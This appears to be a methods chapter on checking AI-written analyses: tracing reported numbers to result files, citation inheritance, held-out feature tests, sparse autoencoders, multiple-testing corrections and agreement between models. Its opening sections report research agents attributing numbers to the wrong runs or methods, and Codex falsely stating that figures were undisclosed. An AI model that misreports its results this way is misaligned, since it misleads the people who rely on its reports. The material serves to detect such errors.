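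Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that submissions most often failed the criteria that compare the paper with the work. Of the verdicts on whether the paper matched the code, 52% were failures, as were 38% of those on whether numbers were traceable. In typical failures, a paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions where the agent had run nine. Submissions failed the criteria aimed at overt cheating, such as writing results directly into the code, about 1% of the time.

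The team then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

| Label | Numbers |
| --- | --- |
| Traceable to the right result | 158 |
| In the files, but only for something else | 47 |
| Not found in the files | 6 |

Forty-seven of the 53 unsupported numbers were in the agent's own files but belonged to another run, metric or experiment. The sample over-represented some kinds of numbers, and correcting for this lowers the share to 81%. One paper gave the proposed method a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the baseline that the method was supposed to improve on. Another reported a standard deviation as an error rate. A third reported a hardware overhead of 1.57 times, but the only match was a log line for a step that took 1.57 seconds.

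Searching the files for each value found a match for 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. Alfaqeeh and colleagues conclude that agents mostly misattribute real results rather than invent them. This is plausible for cases like the baseline's score, but the matches are weaker evidence than they seem. When the team made reported numbers wrong by altering their last digits, 88% of the altered numbers also matched something in the files, so an invented number would usually fall in the "something else" row too. The six numbers marked "not found" were not necessarily invented either. Some came from earlier literature, and others may be calculations that the agent never saved.

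### Matching the context as well as the value

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that tests whether a number belongs to the result that the paper describes. It uses fixed rules and no language model:

1. It extracts each number that has at least two significant digits and a decimal point, percent sign or exponent. It also takes the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
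2. It finds every entry in the result files that rounds to that number. It ignores long lists of raw data, the paper's own text and the agent's code.
3. It scores how well the words around the number match the words in each entry's label and file path, and keeps the best score.
4. It repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, called *decoys*, to see whether they do as well.

If *C* is the set of words around the number and *E* the set of words attached to the entry, the score is

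*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The numerator counts the words the two sets share, and the denominator lowers the score for long, generic contexts that overlap with almost everything. Suppose 16 different words surround a number. If an entry has a four-word label and all four words are among the 16, it scores 4 / (4 × 4) = 0.25. If only one of the four is among them, the two sets contain 19 different words in total, and the score is 1 / (√19 × 4) = 0.06. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12.

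The decoys guard against coincidence. For 0.4583 they are 0.4573, 0.4575 and so on up to 0.4593, in steps of two in the last digit and without 0.4583 itself. Each decoy keeps the original context. If *k* of the ten score at least as high as the real number, the checker calculates

*p* = (1 + *k*) / 11

and requires *p* to be at most 0.1. One decoy that does as well gives 2/11, or 0.18, so the real number has to beat all ten.

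In one paper, an agent reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched. The better one, 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", scored 0.38, and no decoy scored as high, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, and the checker did not certify the number. Both decisions agree with the human labels.

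The checker certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. Among the submissions that the team had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of the 29 certified results were traceable. Two of the paper's authors made the traceability labels without seeing the checker's verdicts. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, after one of them revised four labels that broke the written rules.

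On the labelled numbers, the context score raised the traceable share of accepted numbers from 77% to 92%. The decoy test didn't raise it further, but it cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that passed from 18.9% to 1.3%. The decoy test would matter most if an agent invented results.

The main weakness is coverage, which was only 23% after correcting for the sampling. Most of the uncertified numbers were traceable, 57% in one sample and 72% in the other. The checker often missed them because a sentence reported several results at once, which diluted the match, or because a log line with a generic label scored higher than the right entry. Reading "not verified" as "false" would therefore be wrong more often than right, so a person should check these numbers.

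Coverage should be much better if the pipeline stores results under descriptive labels, because a label such as "double_charge_share_july_december" is easier to match than "result_2". Alfaqeeh and colleagues also recommend inserting numbers into the text directly from the result files, which they expect would prevent most misattribution.

### A model as verifier, and a second judge

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the task to Claude Opus 5.5. For each number, they gave it the labelling guide, the context and the three best-matching entries. Claude accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, while the checker accepted 49%. But Claude also accepted 19 of the 53 untraceable numbers, compared with seven for the checker. All 19 were real values attached to the wrong thing, the error a reader is least likely to notice.

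The checker and the model work well together. Of the 129 numbers that nobody had used for tuning, both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. When the checker did not certify a number but the model classified it as traceable, the model was right 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to decide what a person should read first, but not to accept numbers automatically.

The checker's results also differed from the official judge's for one agent, Claude Opus 5.5. Across the 99 submissions it could process, the checker certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 8 to 17% for each of the other seven agents. Claude Opus 5.5 was at 14%, although the judge had rated its integrity almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The judge's rubric had only two or three criteria about numbers per submission, so the judge may have checked a few headline results and missed the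 rest.

The difference could also come from how the agents label their files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reject this because the checker had certified about half of the hand-labelled traceable numbers for both GPT-5.6 Sol and the other agents. But they deliberately drew roughly 40% of the labelled sample from certified numbers, which would make those shares similar anyway.

To see how much the integrity verdicts depend on the judge, the team had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 submissions with the same instructions and rubric. The software that let the judge read files was different, so the model isn't the only thing that changed. The second judge passed 12 submissions and the official judge had passed six. They disagreed on eight: the second judge passed seven that the first had failed, and failed one that the first had passed. (The team had included extra passing submissions on purpose, so neither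 number is a pass rate for the whole benchmark.)

Both judges put OpenAI's agents first, Anthropic's second and the open-weight ones last. The second judge was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, which might reflect bias towards its own model family or just chance. Each judge gave nearly the same verdicts when it graded a submission again, so rerunning a judge wouldn't have revealed the problem. Nobody established which judge was right when they disagreed, and judges that agree may be making the same mistake.

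### Claims without their own citation

Long reports rarely repeat a citation in every sentence, and a checker that looks only at cited sentences will miss much of the text. In Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, a benchmark for research reports written by AI, only 62.5% of the claims that could be checked against a source had a citation of their own. Their system traces the rest back to earlier sentences, as in this example:

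| Sentence in the report | Source to check |
| --- | --- |
| Multi-junction solar cells achieved efficiencies above 45% in laboratories | Its own citation |
| The increase is due to layering different semiconductor materials | Inherited from the sentence before |
| The better efficiency will reduce the land that solar farms need | Inherited from the previous paragraph |
| The panels can withstand a Category 4 hurricane | None |

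A model first splits the report into claims and sorts them into six types. The table shows three: claims with their own citation, claims that rely on a citation in the same section, and claims that rely on one further back. The hurricane claim is of a fourth type, which needs a source but has none. The other two types are recaps of the report and statements that need no citation, such as common knowledge. When an uncited claim relies on an earlier sentence, the model identifies that sentence, and the claim takes that sentence's citation. This increased the share of checkable claims the system could check to about 91%.

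Han and colleagues compared the inherited citations with expert annotations for 131 claims. About 71% of the inherited citations were right, and the system found 74% of the citations it should have found. Collecting every citation in a wide window around the claim found 93% of them, but only 56% of the citations collected this way were right. A wrongly inherited citation does limited harm, because a second step checks whether the source supports the claim. For example, the solar-farm claim inherits a source on laboratory efficiency, which may well not mention land.

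The hurricane claim raises another denominator problem. DEER's factuality score is the share of cited claims that are supported, counting inherited citations as well as a claim's own, so a claim without any source doesn't lower it. Dropping the citations for a report's weakest claims could therefore raise its score. Han and colleagues partly address this with a separate score for the share of all claims that have a source to check.

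The same tracing works for a report on complaints. If one sentence gives the 3,000 double charges and the next adds that "most of these came from the app", the second depends on the query behind the first, so the checker should count how many of those 3,000 complaints came from the app.

### Testing a claim of absence

A claim that something never occurs in the dataset, such as "Nobody threatened legal action", has no row to link to as evidence. The first step in checking it is to look up in the trail how many complaints the model read. If 60 of the 10,000 calls failed, the finding applies to 9,940 complaints.

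Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that summarised shift logs for the next crew and sometimes left required sections empty without explanation. The developers tested it on 15 synthetic logs, and every failing summary came from a shift with no system conditions recorded. They changed the software to write an entry stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing.

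The next step is to search all the complaints for a counterexample. A program can look for words such as "solicitor", "lawyer" and "court". A model can also read each complaint and quote any threat it finds. It should read them one at a time and be allowed to answer "none". In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), GLM 4.6, now an old model, read about 200,000 tokens of documents and invented answers to nearly three quarters of the questions about things that weren't in them.

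A search can also miss real threats. A model that catches 90% of true cases has a 10% chance of missing the only threat in the data. With three threats, the chance of missing all three is 0.1% if the misses are independent. They often aren't, because the model can miss the same indirect wording every time. The analyst can test the search by adding 20 invented complaints that threaten legal action in different ways, including indirect ones such as "you will be hearing from my brother, who does this for a living". If the search finds only 12 of them, the report shouldn't claim there were no threats.

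False claims that a figure is missing can be common. In Luo and colleagues' memos, Codex wrote 132 times that a company had not disclosed a figure that was in the filings. These errors made up a third of its contradicted claims. The Home Depot memo, for example, lists comparable sales growth as "not disclosed", although the company's earnings release gives it as 0.8%. The instructions told all four agents to write this when information was unavailable, but the other three made the mistake only twice between them. The instruction is sensible, but a program should search the source for the figure before accepting the answer.

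Sometimes the data can't settle a claim. If the complaints don't record customers' ages, a search can't confirm or refute the claim that "no pensioners were affected". *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026) instructs a checking agent to return the verdict "not enough info" whenever a table lacks the data a claim needs. The claim about pensioners should get the same verdict and be removed from the report.

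## Testing whether a feature holds across the whole dataset

Analysts often don't know in advance which features matter, so they ask the model to find some. It may report that a theme recurs throughout a set of customer complaints, or that customers who left the company complained about different things from those who stayed. Such reports usually come with a few quotations. Even if these are all genuine and support the feature, they are weak evidence that it holds across the dataset, because a model can find ten good examples of almost anything in 10,000 complaints.

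Suppose 2,000 of the complaints came from customers who later closed their accounts. The model proposes that these customers had to explain their problem more than once, and gives ten perfect quotations. Someone then checks all 10,000 complaints for the feature:

| | Customers who left | Customers who stayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explained the problem more than once | 240 | 960 |
| Did not | 1,760 | 7,040 |
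| Share with the feature | 12% | 12% |

The model had 240 real examples to quote from, so finding ten was easy. But the feature is just as common among customers who stayed, so it doesn't help explain why people leave. More quotations from customers who left wouldn't reveal this, because the comparison depends on the other 8,000 complaints.

Clusters have the same problem. If a model reads a few complaints from a cluster and names it "rude staff", the name might fit 30% of the complaints in the cluster and 30% of those outside it.

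### Proposing on one half and testing on the other

A fair test takes four steps:

1. Split the complaints at random into two halves of 5,000, and show the model only the first half when it proposes features.
2. Rewrite each proposal as a criterion that another reader could apply to a single complaint. "Communication problems" is too vague. "The customer says they described the same problem to the company at least twice" leaves much less to interpretation.
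3. Apply the criterion to every complaint in the second half, without telling the reader which group a complaint belongs to.
4. Compare how often each group meets the criterion.

The test needs data the model hasn't seen, because the model proposes whatever stands out in the text it reads, and some of that is there by chance. A chance pattern in the first half of the dataset probably won't reappear in the second half.

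Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, measure the difference with a *separation score*:

*S* = | E[*Y* | *Z* = 1] − E[*Y* | *Z* = 0] |

Here *Y* is 1 if the customer left and 0 otherwise, and *Z* is 1 if the complaint meets the criterion. In the table above, 240 of the 1,200 customers with the feature left, as did 1,760 of the 8,800 without it. Both shares are 20%, so *S* = 0. If 400 of the 1,200 and 1,600 of the 8,800 had left instead, the shares would be 33% and 18%, and *S* would be 0.15.

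Related texts also have to go in the same half. If one customer wrote five complaints, for example, all five should stay together. Otherwise the model could propose a feature that describes only that customer and appear to confirm it on his other complaints. Movva and colleagues kept excerpts from the same speech together and made sure that no headline used for training also appeared in the test data.

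A feature can score highly just by restating the groups. On restaurant reviews, one rival method that the team tested proposed "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience", which predicted star ratings very well only because it means almost the same thing as a low rating. On the complaints, "says they are closing their account" would score just as well without being useful.

### Differences with another explanation

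Some misleading differences appear in both halves. Suppose customers who left were more likely to complain by phone, and people who phone are more likely to mention waiting on hold:

| | Customers who left | Customers who stayed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone complaints | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Share of these that mention waiting on hold | 25% | 25% |
| Web complaints | 400 | 6,000 |
| Share of these that mention waiting on hold | 5% | 5% |
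| Share of all complaints that mention it | 21% | 10% |

Customers who left mention waiting about twice as often as customers who stayed, but within each channel the two groups mention it equally often. A random split of the dataset won't expose this, because both halves contain the same imbalance in channels.

Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, point out that talk of national parks helps predict a US politician's party, but mostly because some states have much more public land than others. Their method has the researcher name background variables that might matter, such as policy area or time period, then searches for differences within each subgroup. One version subtracts the subgroup's average from both the feature and the outcome, and gives more weight to rare subgroups. In a test on bill summaries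 with planted differences, where the relevant topics were scarce in one group, this version recovered the differences with an F1 score of 0.53, against 0.23 for the standard method.

That version fails if a difference changes direction between subgroups, for example if a feature is more common among leavers on the phone but less common among leavers on the web. Xu and colleagues handle this with a separate term for each combination of feature and subgroup. Both versions work only if someone thinks of the right variable and the data includes it.

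### Sparse autoencoders as a source of features

A language model that reads a few dozen complaints can only propose features it detects in them. Movva and colleagues built HypotheSAEs, a method that searches the whole training set instead.

An embedding model first turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers. The list captures much of the text's meaning, but nobody can interpret the numbers individually. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small neural network that converts this list into a second one, in which nearly all the numbers are zero, and is trained to rebuild the original from it. For speeches in the US Congress, the second list had 4,096 numbers, of which at most 32 could be nonzero for any one speech. Because of this limit, the network rebuilds the original list best if each number in the second list stands for something that recurs across speeches, such as the national debt. Researchers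 call the numbers in the second list neurons, latents or features, and a neuron is active on a text if its number isn't zero.

If *e* is the original list, the network computes

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*A*(*e* − *b*) + *c*)) and *ê* = *Bz* + *b*

TopK keeps the *k* largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. Training adjusts *A*, *B*, *b* and *c* to make the rebuilt list *ê* as close as possible to *e*. It doesn't use any information about which group a text belongs to.

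HypotheSAEs then fits a regression that predicts the outcome from the neurons, with a penalty that sets most of their weights to zero. It adjusts the penalty until the researcher's chosen number of neurons remains, for example 20.

At this point each neuron is only a number. To label one, GPT-4o reads ten texts on which the neuron is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, then describes what the first ten share and the others lack. Other methods use texts with zero activation as the contrast. Movva and colleagues chose texts with weak activation because they make the descriptions more precise. For example, almost any mention of money would distinguish refund requests from random complaints, but if the contrast includes complaints about high prices, the description has to mention refunds.

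HypotheSAEs then tests each label by having GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, apply it to 100 strongly active and 100 weakly active texts without seeing the activations, and computes an F1 score from the answers. It generates three labels per neuron and keeps the best. The paper compares two labels for one neuron in the restaurant data. "Mentions disputes or issues related to billing or refunds" had an F1 of 0.79 and explained 10% of the variation in star ratings. A vaguer label, about management responding to a problem, explained 0.3%, which was not significant. The same model wrote both labels from examples of the same neuron, so a plausible label can lose nearly all of the neuron's association with star ratings.

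Movva and colleagues also prove that a description's separation score can differ from its neuron's by at most

δ = (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(Pr[description absent], Pr[neuron inactive])

This explains why accurate labels matter, but the guarantee is loose. If F1 is 0.79, either precision or recall is at most 0.79, so δ is at least 0.21. The significant features that HypotheSAEs found in news headlines had separation scores of only 0.09 to 0.26. The description therefore needs its own test on held-out data, even when its neuron separates the groups well.

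### How many proposed features survive

Movva and colleagues ran that test on three datasets. They looked for features that predict which of two headlines gets more clicks, how many stars a restaurant review gives, and which party a congressional speaker belongs to. Each method proposed 20 features per dataset, and GPT-4o-mini applied them to between 4,400 and 12,000 held-out items. A single regression then tested all 20 together, so a method gained nothing by proposing the same feature twice. The table shows how many features were significant at a threshold of 0.0025, which is the usual 0.05 divided by 20.

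| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Total of 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| NLParam (labels the neurons of a network trained on the outcome) | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 |
| BERTopic (names clusters of similar texts) | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 |
| HypoGeniC (asks a language model for differences directly) | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 |

HypotheSAEs did much better than the others, but a quarter of its features still failed. Asking a language model directly is probably the most common approach, and two thirds of the features it produced failed. All these models are old, and current ones may well propose better features, but those features would still need testing.

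The features that passed often separated the groups only slightly. For headlines, the individual features had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and all 20 together reached 0.69. In the speeches, "discusses economic growth or growth rates" was significant with a separation score of 0.01. It passed because the regression adjusted for the other 19 features. A report should give the share in each group, since "significantly more common" could describe a difference of one percentage point.

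*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the internal states of Llama 3.3 70B. It has about 61,500 labelled neurons, so the method can work on a small dataset without new training. To compare two collections, the method counts how many texts in each collection activate each neuron and ranks the neurons by the difference. A language model then summarises the top 200 neurons as at most ten proposed features, and an LLM judge checks every text for each feature.

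The team compared Grok-4's answers to 1,000 prompts with those of nine other models. According to the judge, Grok-4 clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further interaction 46 points more often. The judge seems to have tested these differences on the same answers used to find them, so the figures may be slightly too high, but chance can't explain gaps this large. Across the team's comparisons, the tool generally found bigger differences than language models alone, and the language models cost two to eight times as much.

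In another test, Jiang and colleagues hid ten texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with lots of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The autoencoder method found the combinations, but a language model given all 1,000 texts found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. This is probably the best argument for using an autoencoder when an analyst is looking for something rare and unexpected in the complaints.

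Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Position* and argue that autoencoders are good at discovering unknown concepts but often worse than simpler methods at detecting known ones. One study they cite covered 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including just asking a language model, beat the autoencoder. So it makes sense to use the autoencoder to suggest the feature, then have a person or language model apply the written criterion.

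### Neurons that miss matching texts

A label comes from texts that activate the neuron, so it gives no information about similar texts that don't. A neuron whose examples all mention refunds might respond to only half the refund requests in the data.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, test for this by creating new examples. They collect 15 passages that activate a neuron, and GPT-4.1-mini writes ten similar ones. The neuron's *sensitivity* is the share of the new passages that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini sees the original passages but not the neuron's label, because a bad label could lead it to write passages that shouldn't activate the neuron.

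Of 1,347 neurons that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of how well a description predicts their activity, 82 (about 6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages that should have activated them, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new passages were poor imitations of the original examples, the team showed reviewers 62 that had failed to activate their neurons. The reviewers rated 79% of these "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the neuron.

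The true share of insensitive neurons could be higher or lower, because the team excluded rare neurons and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. This left 2,061 of the 10,000 sampled neurons. Autoencoders with more neurons had lower average sensitivity.

One known cause is that a general neuron may not activate when a more specific one does. For example, a "math" neuron may not activate on algebra if there is also an "algebra" neuron. In the complaints, a "billing error" neuron might likewise not activate on double charges. If double charges then became more common, a count based on the general neuron could make billing errors appear to fall. Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem in their final figures by having the judge apply the written label to every text.

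The same test works without an autoencoder, as with the 20 invented complaints that threatened legal action.

### Two hundred features and ten false findings

A model can easily propose 200 features. If none of them really differs between the groups and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, about ten will look significant by chance (200 × 0.05), and the model could still support each of those ten with accurate quotations from the dataset. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

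When some of the features are real, the share of findings that are false matters most. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) gives the example of 10,000 features, of which 100 are real. Even if the tests detect all 100, they also wrongly select 5% of the other 9,900, so 495 of the 595 findings, or about 83%, are false.

The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 200 features, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.00025, which keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%. Suppose that in the held-out half, 15% of the 1,000 customers who left meet a criterion, and 12% of the 4,000 who stayed do. The p-value is about 0.01, which would be decent evidence if the analyst had tested only this feature, but is far above the threshold for 200.

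Bonferroni misses many real differences. If the analyst can tolerate a few false findings, she can control the *false discovery rate*, the average share of findings that are false. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *i*-th with *i* × 0.05/200. It accepts every feature up to the last one that passes. Suppose the five smallest are these, and no larger one passes:

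| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.00025 | 0.00050 |
| 3 | 0.0006 | 0.00025 | 0.00075 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 0.00025 | 0.00100 |
| 5 | 0.0100 | 0.00025 | 0.00125 |

Bonferroni accepts one feature, and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. But Benjamini–Hochberg's guarantee requires the tests to be independent or related in particular ways, and the overlap between features of text is complicated. For example, a complaint that mentions a refund is likely to mention a payment too.

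Carlson's framework drops that requirement. It uses an existing autoencoder to check each text for thousands of concepts, tests every concept, and only then has a language model describe the ones that pass. The researcher chooses a number *k*, and the framework guarantees that, in large samples, the chance of *k* or more false findings is at most 5%. With *k* = 1, this is the same guarantee the Bonferroni correction gives.

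To set the threshold for *k* = 5, software draws a random number for each person and multiplies that person's deviations from the average, for every concept, by that number. It then recalculates all the test statistics and records the fifth largest. It repeats this many times, and the threshold is the value that the fifth largest exceeds in only 5% of the repeats. Using the same number for all of a person's concepts preserves the way concepts occur together, so the method doesn't have to allow for the worst possible overlap, as Bonferroni does.

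Carlson applied this to an experiment in which some participants read an expert's explanation of US inflation and later gave their own. The experiment produced 758 responses, which were tested for 5,420 concepts. Bonferroni accepted 97 concepts, while the new method accepted 106 with *k* = 1 and 162 with *k* = 5. In a second experiment, the numbers were 3, 3 and 17. Most of the gain comes from setting *k* to 5, which means accepting up to four false findings. Four would be a small share of the 162 findings but could be nearly a quarter of the 17. Many of the findings are near-duplicates, so the 162 concepts represent far fewer separate discoveries.

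The guarantee covers whether a concept differs between the groups, but not the concept's description, which Carlson tests separately on held-out responses. A description counts as good if it predicts the concept's presence with more than 75% accuracy. Like overall agreement, accuracy is a weak standard for rare concepts, because a description that fits none of the responses can still pass. Carlson also defines precision and recall for descriptions, which would be more informative.

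Corrections like these need an accurate count of the tests. Carlson's autoencoder fixes the list of concepts before anyone looks at the data. When a language model reads the complaints and proposes 20 features, nobody knows how many other patterns it might have proposed, so dividing the significance threshold by 20 isn't enough if the analyst tests the features on the same complaints. It is enough if she tests each feature once on the held-out half and reports the failures too.

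She can also run a placebo test, which Carlson recommends for checking the choice of *k*. She shuffles the "left" and "stayed" labels at random and reruns the whole analysis, so any difference it finds is false. If the pipeline reports 15 convincing differences between the two random groups, it isn't reliable enough to use on the real ones.

### When the same model proposes and applies the feature

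Suppose the model proposes that customers who left "doubt that the company's apology was sincere". It then applies this criterion to the held-out complaints, and marks 30% of complaints from customers who left and 20% from those who stayed as meeting it. With 5,000 complaints, chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. But the model might in practice be marking any long, formal complaint. The difference between the groups would then be real, and would reappear in new samples, but the description would be wrong.

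So the held-out test shows only that the model answers "yes" more often for one group. It doesn't show that people would interpret the criterion the same way. Running the model again doesn't settle this, since it can repeat the same misreading every time.

Autoencoders provide a partial safeguard, because the model has to predict the activity of a separate network. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to detect AI-written text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote a description of each neuron from 10 documents, then used it to predict how active the neuron was on 50. The team kept only neurons whose predicted and actual activity had a correlation above 0.7. Although Gemini did both jobs, it couldn't get a high score just by agreeing with itself. However, it could use a word in the same unusual sense when writing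 the description and when predicting from it, and the score wouldn't reveal that.

The study also shows why testing on held-out data from the same source isn't always enough. An ordinary neural detector had an F1 of 98 on held-out texts similar to its training data, but 75 on texts from new sources. The best detector built from the labelled neurons scored 91 on the similar texts and 92 on the new sources. Features that separate this year's complaints may likewise fail to separate next year's.

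Using a different model to apply the criterion helps if the two models don't share a misreading. Carlson had Claude Sonnet write the descriptions and Gemma 4 test them. A person can check more directly by applying the criterion to a sample of complaints and comparing their labels with the model's answers.

That sample should include "yes" and "no" answers from both groups, because the model's errors can differ between them. Suppose 12% of the complaints in each group really express doubt about the apology, and the model catches all of them. If it also wrongly answers "yes" for 15% of the other complaints from customers who left, perhaps because they sound angrier, but for only 5% of the others from customers who stayed, it will report doubt in 25% of the first group and 16% of the second. The model's errors would account for the whole difference, which would still easily pass a held-out test.

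## What agreement between models shows

An analyst without trusted labels can rerun the model on the 10,000 complaints, or give them to other models, and keep only the flags that appear every time. This is probably the most common substitute for an expert, because it is cheap and produces a number that looks like a reliability score. But agreement only shows that a method is consistent, and a consistent method can repeat the same mistakes.

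### High kappa, wrong flags

Researchers often measure consistency with Cohen's *kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two sets of answers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each set kept its overall number of "yes" answers but assigned them to items at random. Suppose a second run also flags 3,000 complaints, 2,750 of which the first run flagged. The two runs agree on 9,500 of the 10,000 complaints, so *p*ₒ is 0.95. By chance they would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58 of them, so kappa is 0.37/0.42, or about 0.88.

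At least 950 of the 2,750 repeated flags are wrong, because 1,200 of the first run's flags were wrong and the second run dropped only 250 flags. Yet a widely used scale labels agreement above 0.80 "almost perfect".

Jain, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics*, report kappas in this range for a real text. They had three models, all now old, each produce six analyses of one interview, in which a therapist describes combining art therapy with ketamine treatment. The average kappa between runs of the same model was 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No person analysed the interview for comparison, and the researchers acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. They still advise that themes found in at least five of six runs need little human review, which doesn't follow from consistency between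 runs.

Even the consistency between runs is doubtful. Each of Gemini's six "consensus" themes appeared in only three to five of the six runs. Six runs make 15 pairs, of which only 10 agree about a theme that appears in five runs and only six agree about a theme that appears in three. The average agreement between runs therefore can't have been above 67%, and kappa is never higher than raw agreement. The reported kappa of 0.91 presumably comes from a looser way of matching themes.

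In *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026) tested a large Qwen model on 348 submissions to a European Commission consultation on AI regulation whose submitters had also answered a survey. The model scored each submission five times for concern about AI safety, on a scale from 0 to 5. The runs agreed almost perfectly, with correlations above 0.99, but the scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the submitters' survey answers about safety. The model may have read the texts correctly, since an organisation can stress a risk in public that it rates as minor in a survey. But anyone who used the scores to measure how worried these organisations were would have been badly wrong, and more runs wouldn't have revealed the error.

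On questions with known answers, agreement between runs is weak evidence of correctness. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed tests in which models answered each question 50 times. On 77% of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, and for 48% of those questions that answer was wrong. These were hard questions for an old model, so the error rate for double charges should be far lower. More worryingly, GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the smaller GPT-4.1 mini but no more accurate.

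Repeating one prompt also makes the labels look more stable than they are. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change the labels considerably, especially when the task requires interpretation. In *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics* (2026), five models agreed with one another less than each agreed with itself.

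### Why a panel ought to help

The argument for asking several models goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more often than not, and they err independently, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. With three voters who are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right if all three are (*p*³) or exactly two are (3*p*²(1 − *p*)), which adds up to

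3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three independent models are each right 80% of the time, their majority answer is right 90% of the time. With nine such models, this rises to 98%.

A majority vote among three copies of the same model would gain nothing, because they would all make the same mistakes. Different models can also make nearly the same mistakes. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made trading calls on shares. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model, because the models' errors had a correlation of 0.96. If the errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time.

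Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for *false agreement*, which occurs when two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Suppose a second model reads the complaints, also with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 85%. Each model wrongly flags 15% of the 8,000 complaints that don't report a double charge. If the models' errors are independent, both wrongly flag the same 2.25% of these complaints (0.15²) and miss the same 1% of the complaints that do report a double charge (0.10²).

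| Correlation of errors | Right flags from both | Wrong flags from both | Precision of shared flags | Cases both miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,620 | 180 | 90% | 20 |
| 0.4 | 1,692 | 588 | 74% | 92 |
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,200 | 60% | 200 |

Keeping only the flags that both models make would raise precision from 60% to 90% if the models' errors were independent, or to 74% if the errors had a correlation of 0.4.

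### Nine judges and two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured these correlations for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Two, MNLI and SNLI, test textual entailment, the task that support checkers perform. In the third, AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct.

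The *effective number of votes* expresses how much independent information a panel provides. The formula comes from survey research, where interviewing five members of one household reveals less than interviewing five strangers. For *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, it is

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

On MNLI, the average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would never raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

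| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 |
| Effective votes from nine judges | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
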